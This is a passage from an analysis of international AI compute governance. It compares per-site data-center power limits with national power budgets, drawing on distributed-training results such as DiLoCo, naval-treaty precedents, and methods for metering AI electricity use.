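Here θ stands for the model's parameters. DiLoCo treats Δ as if it were a gradient and feeds it to a second, "outer" optimizer with momentum, so each update also carries forward part of the earlier ones. All the sites then load the new parameters and start again. Using the outer optimizer works much better than subtracting Δ from the starting parameters, which would give the average of all the copies.

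With 100 steps between exchanges, the sites send about a hundredth as much data as in ordinary training. But they still send it all at once, so they briefly need a fast link. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn while training continues. Combined with rounding the numbers to four bits, this cuts the bandwidth requirement by a factor of about 100, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

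*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which removes the waiting, so a site that breaks down or runs slowly doesn't hold up the others. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends back the result. The team simulated a run on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Ordinary training, with software that works around broken chips, spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for training with eight decoupled groups of chips. Epoch AI preferred a single campus partly because of unreliability, but with this method, dividing the chips into groups makes a very large run more reliable.

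### What low-communication training costs

Unlike ordinary data parallelism, DiLoCo changes the resulting model. Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google (2025) measured the effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by training models of different sizes with one, two, four and eight copies. They compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, with the loss from ordinary training on the same amount of text. The table gives the difference, and a minus sign means that DiLoCo did better.

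| Model size (parameters) | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

Using more copies makes the model worse, but the effect is smaller for larger models. With two copies, DiLoCo beat ordinary training from 2.4 billion parameters upward, apparently because the outer optimizer itself helps. The four-copy results fit the trend less well, as the gap with ordinary training was slightly wider at 10 billion parameters than at 4 billion. This may be because Charles and colleagues predicted the best settings for these two sizes from smaller models instead of searching for them.

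Loss falls very slowly as developers add computation, so even a 1.1% higher loss matters. At the rate seen in the ordinary runs, a developer would need roughly 25% more computation to close the gap for the 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight copies. Epoch AI is more pessimistic, estimating from the same experiments that going from one site to eight requires 1.5 times as much computation for the same result. That is close to the figure for the models of around 300 to 550 million parameters. If the gap keeps narrowing as models grow, 1.5 is too high for a frontier model.

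In *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no difference between their method and ordinary training. Models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained on eight groups of chips did about as well as ordinarily trained models on tests of language and image understanding. The average scores were 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for ordinary training. These results do not rule out a loss as large as the one Charles and colleagues measured, because a model trained with 25% more computation often scores barely higher on such tests.

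### Which split runs have worked

Several developers have already trained models on more than one site, with both fast and slow connections.

| Run | Sites and connection | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several nearby buildings, fast links | Not public |
| Nvidia test, 2025 | Two data centers 1,000 km apart | 340 billion |
| Google, Decoupled DiLoCo | Four US regions, 2 to 5 gigabits per second | 12 billion |
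| INTELLECT-1 | Several continents, ordinary internet | 10 billion |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 participants, ordinary internet | 72 billion |
| Orion-100B (early run) | Single chips around the world, ordinary internet | 100 billion |

Frontier models are normally split over short distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across buildings, and Epoch AI suspects it used two to four buildings drawing perhaps 40 megawatts in total. The 40-megawatt estimate could be off by a factor of two in one direction and five in the other, but if it is right, the whole run would have fit at one site under a 50-megawatt limit. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as other models trained in more than one data center. OpenAI and Google have not published the distances between the data centers.

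Google also has sites at distances that would matter for an aggregation rule. In 2024, Patel and colleagues described three Google sites around Omaha, about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. They reported that Google was installing fast fiber in the area, and they expected the four sites to form a one-gigawatt training cluster by 2026. Under the Sanders bill, the sites would probably count as four data centers.

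Nvidia's test is the best evidence that ordinary data parallelism works over long distances, because the model was large and the two data centers were 1,000 kilometers apart. But the test used two sites, while Epoch AI's design needs 23.

Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo shows how little bandwidth a training run can need. Douillard reports that the links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second were about what existing connections between data centers can provide, and that the run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. But the model in Google's test was small, with 12 billion parameters. According to the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, this kind of distributed computing can supplement the giant clusters behind the largest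 models but cannot replace them, because the most communication-heavy work still needs purpose-built facilities. This objection is weaker for sites near a 100-megawatt limit, because each would hold about 37,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's racks, so the communication-heavy work could stay inside the site.

Projects that train models over the internet are the most technically striking, but they matter least for a site limit. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo, with 100 steps between exchanges. The contributors' machines worked independently for about 38 minutes, then exchanged data for about seven. Epoch AI rates the model about level with a much smaller one from the Chinese company Alibaba that was trained with a similar amount of computation.

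*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger run, which anyone could join without permission. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), about 20 participants contributed eight Nvidia B200 chips each and trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The model is broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in single data centers, but according to *ImportAI 449* it resembles what people were using in 2023 or 2024.

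The newest of these projects divides the model as well as the training text. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a run in which each chip holds only some of the model's layers, so no participant needs a machine large enough for all 100 billion parameters. The run reached about 65% of the speed of a comparable data center. Cruz calls it an early run, and it has not yet produced a finished model to compare with others.

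In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about one-thousandth as much computation as frontier runs. Covenant-72B did not narrow that gap, since even Grok 4, which was no longer new, had used roughly 1,000 times as much computation. Computation had been growing about 20-fold a year for internet runs and about fivefold for frontier runs. If those trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the volunteers and small companies running these projects can collect enough chips this decade, but a government or large company already has the chips and could use the same methods.

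All these examples involve training on text. Reinforcement learning is easier to split, because a site can generate attempts at tasks with a slightly outdated copy of the model instead of waiting for every update. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters by combining attempts from more than 800 machines. A cap on each data center therefore restrains developers less as they rely more on reinforcement learning.

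### How many sites a one-gigawatt run needs

The loss from low-communication training makes it possible to estimate what a site limit would cost a developer who cannot lay fast fiber. Suppose that the developer wants to match a 100-day run on a single one-gigawatt site. Epoch AI's 1.5-fold loss at eight sites corresponds to a loss of N^0.195 at N sites, which grows to about sixfold at 10,000 sites. If each site has P megawatts, then N sites are worth:

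N × P ÷ N^0.195 = P × N^0.805 megawatts

Setting this equal to 1,000 megawatts gives the number of sites. With a limit of 100 megawatts, N^0.805 must equal 10, so N is about 18. The last column repeats the calculation with the smaller efficiency loss from the 2.4-billion-parameter model, where training across eight sites takes 25% more computation.

| Site limit | Sites with dedicated fiber | Sites with Epoch AI's loss | Total power with that loss | Sites with the smaller loss |
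|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 10 | 18 | 1.8 gigawatts | 14 |
| 50 megawatts | 20 | 42 | 2.1 gigawatts | 29 |
| 20 megawatts | 50 | 129 | 2.6 gigawatts | 81 |
| 10 megawatts | 100 | 305 | 3 gigawatts | 175 |

Most of these numbers are far beyond what anyone has tested. Charles and colleagues used at most eight copies, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues briefly used 16 in one experiment with a small model. Eighteen sites is only slightly more than that, but 305 is about 19 times as many. The model in a one-gigawatt run would also be hundreds or thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. Splitting has reduced performance less in larger models and more when there were more copies, and the experiments can't show how these two effects would combine at this scale.

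On Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of data centers costs about $24 billion, including the racks. The additional 0.8 gigawatts under a 100-megawatt limit would therefore cost about $19 billion, and the additional two gigawatts under a 10-megawatt limit would cost almost $50 billion. The entire 4,800-kilometer fiber network in the 23-site design costs $410 million, so a developer who is allowed to lay fiber would do that instead of building the extra capacity.

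A developer without fiber could also accept a longer training run. Ten sites of 100 megawatts would need about 157 days to do what the single site does in 100 days, and a hundred sites of 10 megawatts would need about 245 days. A site limit of 100 megawatts would therefore delay a one-gigawatt run by between five days and two months. Even a limit of 10 megawatts might delay it by less than five months.

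### Limiting the links between sites

A rule that counts sites joined by fast links as one data center would be effective against Epoch AI's design, since hardly anyone needs petabits per second between buildings for other purposes. It would be much less effective against DiLoCo, which needs far less bandwidth between sites.

Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model the size of Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needs about 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges needs 34. If the chips compute only half the time, DiLoCo needs two gigabits per second.

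A threshold of 100 gigabits per second would therefore catch ordinary training of such a model but miss DiLoCo. A threshold of one gigabit per second would catch DiLoCo in most of the simulated cases, but an ordinary business internet connection can carry 10, so practically every data center in a country would count as part of one facility. There doesn't seem to be a good threshold in between. A rule on links would still be worth having, because it would force developers to use the less efficient method and either add sites or train for more months.

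### Whether anyone would notice

Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think people worry too much about split training. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even counting all their sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent a lot of computing power. Building many data centers and laying fiber between them in secret would be difficult.

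A secret project would also need staff. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so other countries might notice if a government recruited them. Barnett adds that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers.

These are strong arguments against a hidden run at the one-gigawatt scale. A government using 305 sites of 10 megawatts, about the smallest size that satellites reliably find, would have to acquire more than a million chips and spend over $70 billion without anyone noticing. The argument about fiber has weakened, because Google has since trained a model over the kind of connections that data centers already have. All the arguments are weaker for smaller runs. Covenant-72B was trained on only about 160 chips and still reached half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues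 would ban training.

Barnett suggests that governments could respond to hidden splitting by lowering the size at which a site needs monitoring, asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or assigning the search to intelligence agencies. Kryś and colleagues think that cloud providers might recognize a run divided among them if they shared information about their customers' data traffic, but consider current work on such monitoring too slow. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would also restrict research on distributed training. That might slow further progress, but Google has already published the methods a developer would need to get started.

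None of this helps against a developer who has declared every site. Other countries might know who owns all 18 data centers, how many chips each one holds and where the cables run, but they would have no violation to object to. To prevent developers from avoiding the limit by splitting a run, the treaty has to limit the total across sites. A separate total for each owner or customer would not be enough, because a government could divide a project among several companies. A total for all AI data centers in the country would include every part of the project, however it was divided.

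## How a national power budget works, alone and with a site limit

Splitting a training run across several sites doesn't get around a national power budget unless some of the sites are secret, because every declared site counts toward the same total. Splitting can also take more power. Epoch AI estimates that a developer without fast fiber needs about 1.8 gigawatts spread across 18 sites to match a single one-gigawatt site. Under a site limit alone, the developer can build the extra 0.8 gigawatts if it pays for them, but if there is a budget and the country has already used all of it, other AI work has to shrink by 0.8 gigawatts to make room.

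### What counts toward the total

Negotiators who choose a budget in gigawatts must also decide whether to count capacity or recorded peaks, as they would with a site limit. The two can differ widely. In 2024, data centers in Amsterdam had contracts with the grid company for 150 megawatts, but their recorded peaks added up to about 100, according to the city's government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026). Operators keep the difference for growth, sudden demand and emergencies.

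At Amsterdam's ratio, a country whose budget limited recorded peaks to 10 gigawatts could hold contracts for 15, and its companies could fill the other five gigawatts with chips as soon as the agreement collapsed. If the budget limited contracts to 10 gigawatts instead, the country's peak draw would be only about 6.7 gigawatts. Counting contracts is stricter and, like a site limit on rated capacity, gives other countries earlier warning. The gap between contracts and peak use would probably be smaller for AI, because most of Amsterdam's data centers rent space to many customers who fill it gradually, while an AI developer wants to use its expensive chips immediately.

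The agreement also has to list the uses it covers. Inspectors cannot tell reinforcement learning from ordinary use by reading a meter, so counting all AI computing is simpler. But they then have to separate AI computing from the other work that data centers do.

A country could also prepare ordinary data centers for quick conversion to AI. The Washington naval treaty dealt with a similar problem by banning peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to six inches (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). An AI agreement could similarly ban uncounted data centers from installing the power supplies and liquid cooling that racks of AI chips need.

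Small sites matter more for a budget than for a site limit. Amsterdam's current restrictions apply to data centers with more than 2,000 square meters of floor space and a grid connection above five megavolt-amperes (roughly five megawatts). If a national budget ignored everything below five megawatts, a country could add an uncounted gigawatt by building 250 sites of four megawatts each. A budget therefore has to count sites much smaller than any sensible site limit.

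### Data centers in other countries

A country's budget could cover the data centers on its territory or those its companies own. Suppose an American company builds a one-gigawatt data center in a Gulf state that has not joined the agreement. If budgets are based on territory, this data center counts toward no country's budget. American companies could keep building there while the United States complied in full, which China would be unlikely to accept. If budgets are based on ownership, the data center counts toward the American budget, and the United States has one gigawatt less to use at home.

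Suppose a Chinese company owns a 200-megawatt data center in a Southeast Asian country that has joined the agreement. Under the host rule, the data center uses 200 megawatts of the host's budget that the host's own companies could have used. Under the owner rule, it uses China's budget, but Chinese officials cannot read the meter or admit inspectors without the host's permission.

Ownership can also be hard to establish. In a pilot round, Singapore awarded 80 megawatts of data center capacity to four bidders. Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* lists the American companies Equinix and Microsoft, the Chinese company GDS Holdings, and a joint venture between the data center company AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. But News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* reports that DayOne, a company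 headquartered in Singapore and not on that list, broke ground on a 20-megawatt data center using capacity from the round. Under an owner rule, negotiators would have to decide whether DayOne's 20 megawatts were Chinese or Singaporean, and how to divide the joint venture's share.

The Washington treaty's limit on each country's total covered its own fleet, wherever the ships were. The size limit covered ships "constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any party, so a country could not build an oversized battleship in a foreign shipyard or let a foreign navy build one in its own. A party also could not give or sell a warship to another country's navy. Like the size limit, a site limit could apply both to every data center on a party's territory and to every one its companies build elsewhere.

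Applying both rules to a total would count many data centers twice. It might be better to count a data center toward its host country's budget if that country has joined, and otherwise toward the budget of its owner's country.

| Rule | American company's site in a Gulf state outside the agreement | Chinese company's site in a Southeast Asian country inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Host country | Nobody's budget | Host's budget |
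| Owner's country | American budget | Chinese budget |
| Host if it has joined, otherwise owner | American budget | Host's budget |

One weakness of the combined rule is that a small country could sell spare budget to Chinese or American companies. The total for all the parties would stay the same, but China or the United States could gain an advantage over the other. The agreement could limit how much of its budget a country may give to foreign companies. Renting is also a loophole, since none of these rules clearly covers a developer that uses chips abroad and owns nothing.

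### Sharing out the total

A government with a national power budget has to decide which companies may use it. It could award permits to the best proposals, give each company a quota based on its past use, or auction the capacity. No country has yet divided up a national AI power budget, but Singapore and Amsterdam have both rationed data center capacity. They did so to save land and electricity and to limit carbon emissions, and their rules cover all kinds of data centers.

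Singapore stopped new data center construction in 2019 (Mallesons, *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application (DC-CFA2)*). The government then released capacity in rounds. It opened a pilot round in 2022 and awarded 80 megawatts in 2023, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. More than 20 proposals competed for capacity in the second round. On August 21, the government provisionally awarded 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (EDB, *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre*, 2026).

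Officials chose the winners on merit, using criteria that included advanced computing for AI, research with local partners, energy efficiency and the use of green energy for at least half of each data center's capacity. Applicants also had to show that total power would be no more than 1.25 times the power of the computing equipment. A government with an AI power budget would have a strong reason to set the same requirement, since lowering the ratio from Epoch AI's figure of 1.35 to 1.25 would allow 8% more computing with the same power.

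Although the awards are equal, a single AI developer could in principle rent all 200 megawatts, because the four winners rent space to other companies and all four data centers will be on Jurong Island. The government will consider in 18 to 24 months whether to hold another round, so it can adjust the pace as it learns more, but it has not committed to a final total.

In 2020 Amsterdam's city council let data centers add up to 670 megavolt-amperes of grid connections by 2030, an average of 67 a year. Neighboring Haarlemmermeer set a ceiling of 750 megavolt-amperes. In DCD's *Amsterdam resumes data center building after year's moratorium*, Judith de Lange of the Dutch data center association explained that companies could exceed the average in one year if they stayed below it in the next. That flexibility would be a mistake in an AI agreement. A training run takes months, so a country could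 exceed its budget one year, make up for it the next, and still have the model it trained.

Amsterdam's ceiling seems to have been far too high to restrain anyone. Data centers' contracts with Liander, the local grid company, grew from about 60 megawatts in 2010 to 150 in 2024, an average of just over six megawatts a year. These figures may leave out data centers that connect directly to the national grid, and contracted power can be lower than the capacity of the connection, but neither seems likely to explain the tenfold difference between this growth and what the ceiling allowed. The grid's capacity was the tighter limit. TenneT, the national grid operator, announced in October 2023 that the province's high-voltage network was full, and large users can expect almost no new connections until about 2032.

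A later draft of the city's policy, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vestigingsbeleid datacenters Amsterdam 2020* (2023), cut the ceiling to 350 megavolt-amperes and reserved all of it for projects already under way. The current version allows no growth except from projects in Weesp, a town that has merged with Amsterdam, and from projects in four areas of the city whose developers had applied or begun talks before December 28, 2023.

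Amsterdam officials also found that they could not enforce a ceiling just by announcing it, because some of the city's more than 450 zoning plans might still have allowed new data centers. The city therefore prepared a single plan for its whole territory that banned data centers above the size threshold, except for projects it had decided to allow. A government that agreed to a national power budget would similarly need the legal authority to refuse projects.

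These restrictions have not stopped every large project. Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam* reported this January that 591 Liander customers were waiting for a new or larger connection, and that the shortage of grid capacity threatened to delay 30,000 homes. Slaughter and May's *Grid connection* explains that grid companies in congested parts of the Netherlands no longer connect customers in the order they apply. The Dutch regulator gives priority to needs such as security, housing, education and health care. A government could divide an AI budget in the same way, for example by putting hospitals ahead of advertising companies.

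An auction would avoid arguments over merit and raise money, but the richest developer could buy most of the budget. Quotas based on past use would be easier for existing companies to accept but would shut out new ones. Negotiators who wanted to prevent very large training runs would also have to consider how each government divided its budget, because a country could comply while giving its entire budget to one company.

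### One training run can use the whole budget

A budget of 10 gigawatts would be large enough for the whole run that Epoch AI designed. A country already using its full budget could make room for such a run without building anything, by pausing other AI work for a few months.

Suppose the country normally uses seven gigawatts to serve customers, one for small experiments and two for its largest training run. If the government moved five gigawatts from customers to the training run for 100 days, the run could use seven gigawatts and do 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 10²⁸. The country's electricity meters would show 10 gigawatts before, during and after the switch.

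AI chips are currently spread across many sites, so a determined government could combine a large number of them for one training run. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing, and that the largest data centers held about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. A country with half the world's total could put 26 times as much computing into one run as the largest site could provide. In practice the increase would be smaller, because companies already train across several sites and different kinds of chips are hard to combine. The increase could still be much larger than what the country could achieve in a few months by building new data centers.

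The switch would cost companies months of revenue, and foreign customers might notice slower service or higher prices. These consequences would probably deter a company acting alone, but a government that expected a decisive advantage from the new model might accept them. If the government took the power from companies' internal research instead of from the services they offer customers, outsiders would be less likely to notice.

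To prevent this, the agreement would need a separate limit on the training run, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, and inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that task into checking that declared work is what a country claims and checking that the country has no undeclared work. One method uses sensors, such as power meters inside the data center, to estimate how much computing took place. Inspectors compare the estimate with the declared total and rerun parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

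The meters for a power budget could supply some of these readings, so a budget could be a step toward a limit on training runs. But the method is not ready, because researchers still need ways to predict how much power a given piece of AI work should draw and to detect code and data designed to fool the check.

### Combining the two limits

A site limit could make it harder to use a country's whole power budget for one training run. The Netherlands already combines a local limit on the total with a rule on the size of each site. While Amsterdam was limiting the growth of its data centers, the national government restricted sites above 10 hectares and 70 megawatts to two locations outside the city.

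The efficiency loss from splitting gives a rough idea of what the two limits would do together. Let B be the national power budget and T the site limit, both in megawatts. If the country puts its entire budget into sites of the largest permitted size, it has N = B ÷ T sites. Training one model across them with low-communication methods reduces the useful power by a factor of N^0.195, on Epoch AI's figures, so the largest run is equivalent to a run on a single site of this size:

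B ÷ (B ÷ T)^0.195 = B^0.805 × T^0.195 megawatts

A country with a budget of 10 gigawatts and a site limit of 100 megawatts has 100 sites. The loss factor is 100^0.195, or about 2.45, so the 10 gigawatts provide as much effective computation as 4.1 gigawatts would without the loss. In 100 days, that would be about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still 40 times the computation used for Grok 4.

The table compares this case with a lower site limit and a smaller budget. The 2.4-billion-parameter model again has the smaller loss.

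| Budget | Site limit | Sites | Largest run with Epoch AI's loss | Largest run with the smaller loss | Largest run with dedicated fiber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigawatts | None | 1 | 10 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts |
| 10 gigawatts | 100 megawatts | 100 | 4.1 gigawatts | 6.1 gigawatts | Almost 10 gigawatts |
| 10 gigawatts | 10 megawatts | 1,000 | 2.6 gigawatts | 4.8 gigawatts | Almost 10 gigawatts |
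| 5 gigawatts | 100 megawatts | 50 | 2.3 gigawatts | 3.3 gigawatts | Almost 5 gigawatts |

Halving the budget reduces the largest run more than cutting the site limit to a tenth does. With Epoch AI's loss, negotiators could halve the largest run by cutting the budget from 10 gigawatts to about 4.2. To halve it with the site limit alone, they would have to cut the limit by a factor of 35, from 100 megawatts to just under 3. That is well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find data centers.

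These numbers are only illustrative, because the experiments behind them used far fewer sites and Epoch AI calls its own extrapolation to 10,000 sites naive. The comparison between the two limits is more reliable than the individual figures, because the national budget has a stronger effect than the site limit under either estimate of the loss.

A developer with 100 sites could also make up for the loss by training for 245 days instead of 100. The longer run would use about 59 terawatt-hours instead of 24, so a budget in terawatt-hours would at least account for the extra time.

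The site limit hardly matters if dedicated fiber connects the data centers, so it adds much to a national budget only if the agreement also restricts fast links between sites. Otherwise its main benefit is delay, since a government that wanted to combine its data centers would first have to lay the cables.

A very low site limit would also make the budget harder to check. To verify a 10-gigawatt total, inspectors might have to visit a thousand 10-megawatt sites instead of ten 1-gigawatt sites, and a few dozen undeclared sites would be much harder to notice among a thousand. If negotiators want both limits, a site limit near 100 megawatts would work better with a budget than one near 10.

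### What happened when a treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their total

The Washington treaty of 1922 allows a rare comparison because it limited both the size of each ship and each country's total tonnage for some types of warship, but only size for others. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed that no capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) could exceed 35,000 tons. They also limited total capital ship tonnage to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had both kinds of limit. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, but each navy could build as many cruisers as it liked.

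Countries soon began building cruisers up to the limit. A 1925 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past predicted a new arms race in cruisers instead of battleships. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament*, from American Foreign Relations, describes admirals rushing to build ships just under 10,000 tons. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular used cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets.

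But the race was uneven. According to Braisted (1991), *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, in 1927 the British Empire was building 13 heavy cruisers, the type with eight-inch guns, and Japan was building or planning eight. The United States had authorized eight in 1924 but had started only two. It expanded its program after talks on cruiser limits failed in Geneva in 1927, and by February 1929 it had built, begun or authorized 23.

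The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) says several navies were already building fast light cruisers with six-inch guns before the Washington conference, but credits the conference with creating the 10,000-ton type. The evidence suggests that the limit on battleships made cruisers more attractive and that the size limit for cruisers became their standard size. Political rivalry and the failure in Geneva then did much to increase the number of cruisers.

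Agreeing on a total for cruisers took eight years, partly because the navies wanted different ships. Britain had long trade routes to patrol and asked for at least 70 cruisers, about 600,000 tons in all. The United States wanted fewer, larger ships and had proposed a ceiling of 250,000 to 300,000 tons. The two countries and Japan agreed on separate totals for heavy and light cruisers in the London treaty of 1930 (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

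| Country | Heavy cruisers in 1927 | Heavy cruisers allowed in 1930 | Heavy-cruiser total | Light-cruiser total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 begun, 6 more authorized | 18 | 180,000 tons | 143,500 tons |
| British Empire | 13 under construction | 15 | 146,800 tons | 192,200 tons |
| Japan | 8 under construction or planned | 12 | 108,400 tons | 100,450 tons |

The totals stopped the race at a higher level than in 1927, but they did cut existing plans. According to an April 1930 newspaper report in Papers Past, the British navy minister told Parliament that Britain had given up three planned heavy cruisers, Japan would stay at 12, and the United States had agreed to finish no more than 15 of its 23 before 1936, with an option on three more. Similarly, a country that negotiates a total for AI a few years after a site limit might have to accept most of what its rivals built in the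 meantime.

The London negotiators also had to compare ships that differed in age and guns. In 1929, American officials proposed a "yardstick" that would adjust a cruiser's tonnage for both. Admiral Hilary Jones, the navy's leading expert on arms limitation, thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value at the end of its 20-year life, while the navy's General Board said 50%. AI negotiators would have a similar argument about how to compare old and new chips.

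A national power budget could cover all AI work, or negotiators could set separate budgets for training and for ordinary use and allow small transfers between them. Naval negotiators faced a similar choice in 1926. France and its allies wanted each navy to have a single total tonnage that it could divide among ships as it chose, while the United States, Britain and Japan defended separate limits for each category of ship. The London treaty later allowed transfers of up to 10% between light cruisers and destroyers.

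Other clauses would be useful in an AI agreement. The London treaty let a party exceed its totals if a country not bound by the limits built enough ships to threaten that party's security. The party had to give notice and reasons, and the others could then build in proportion. This clause was needed because France and Italy had not accepted the totals. In Washington, Japan had accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States partly in exchange for an American promise not to build new fortifications in much of the Pacific. A country behind in AI might similarly demand something in return for accepting a smaller budget.

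The comparison with warships fails in two ways. Ten data centers can train one large model together, so a site limit without a total is even weaker than the 1922 limit on cruisers, which could not be combined into a battleship. A company can also switch chips from serving customers to training much faster than a navy could replace a light cruiser with a heavy one, which took years. That makes separate budgets for training and ordinary use harder to enforce than separate totals for different types of ship.

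Warships were also easier to count. Governments owned them, and the parties had to report the size and main guns of each new one. Even so, Britain revealed at Geneva that it had measured its battleships in a different kind of ton, and that they came to about 604,000 tons by the treaty's measure. The ratio of the British, American and Japanese fleets was therefore closer to 6:5:3 than to the 5:5:3 the Americans had intended. An AI power budget would have to cover thousands of privately owned buildings, many of which run AI and ordinary computing on the same electricity supply.

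## Counting a country's AI electricity

A government with a national power budget has to show its rivals how much of the budget it has used. To do this, it needs a complete list of its AI data centers, a reading of the electricity each one uses, and a figure for how much of that electricity runs AI. For a country with 500 data centers that draw 60 megawatts each, or 30 gigawatts in total, some parts of this account would be accurate to a fraction of a percent, and others could be wrong by gigawatts.

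### Listing the sites

The government could start with records it already has, such as grid connection contracts, building permits and company filings. It could also order operators to register. The European Commission requires every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database, though its aims are energy efficiency and water use.

About 770 data centers reported in the first round, roughly 36% of the more than 2,000 that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Green Web Foundation writes in *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* that no data center in Czechia reported and only about one in six in Ireland did. The foundation knew of no consequences for not reporting.

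This scheme was new, and later rounds may go better. *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in September the Commission proposed public ratings for individual data centers, with the first labels due in 2027. But almost two thirds of the operators were missing from the list even though they had no treaty to evade. An AI agreement would need a stronger incentive to register, such as a rule that utilities may not supply unregistered sites.

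The other parties would also want their own list of data centers to compare with the official one. Epoch AI has built such a list from permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities on it hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites, and a government with more staff and better satellites would find more.

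The chips' owners are easier to trace than their locations. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more research could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s would draw about one gigawatt, and in 100 days they could do about five times the computation that went into Grok 4. Nobody has evidence that such a cluster exists, but a rival could not rule it out from public records.

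### Measuring the electricity

Grid electricity is the easiest part to count because utilities already meter it for billing. If the data center has its own meter, the two readings should agree apart from small losses. If the utility recorded sending 60 megawatts and the data center recorded receiving 55, the difference would need an explanation. Foreign governments usually can't make this comparison from published data. Only 10% of the world's electricity use falls under open-data policies, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency.

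A utility's meter doesn't measure electricity generated on site. xAI ran 20 gas turbines at Colossus without permits, and outsiders found out only because civil-society groups paid for flights over the site, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*. The IEA thinks that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation could be powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. It expects the world's data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 108 gigawatts. If the gas plants ran at full capacity all year, a count based on grid meters would miss between 14% and 25% of the world total.

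Inspectors can count a site's gas turbines from the air, but adding up the turbines' capacity would overestimate the site's electricity use. The IEA calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% more on-site gas capacity than its demand for a reliable supply, so a 60-megawatt data center might have 78 to 102 megawatts of turbines. A meter on each generator would measure its actual output, and inspectors could compare the readings with the site's gas deliveries.

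The electricity a site uses is then:

Use = grid supply + on-site generation − power sold to the grid − power stored in batteries

A data center that takes 50 megawatts from the grid, generates 15 and sells 5 uses 60. Power drawn from its batteries counts as negative storage. The country must not count the generator's 15 megawatts again under power plants, which is an easy mistake if one ministry collects figures from generators and another from data centers.

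A budget in gigawatts also needs a rule on how long a peak has to last before it counts. The IEA reports that the power draw of servers in AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second, and operators are installing batteries to smooth the load. Hourly averages would be good enough for a treaty, since a few seconds of extra power add almost nothing to a training run.

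### Separating AI from other computing

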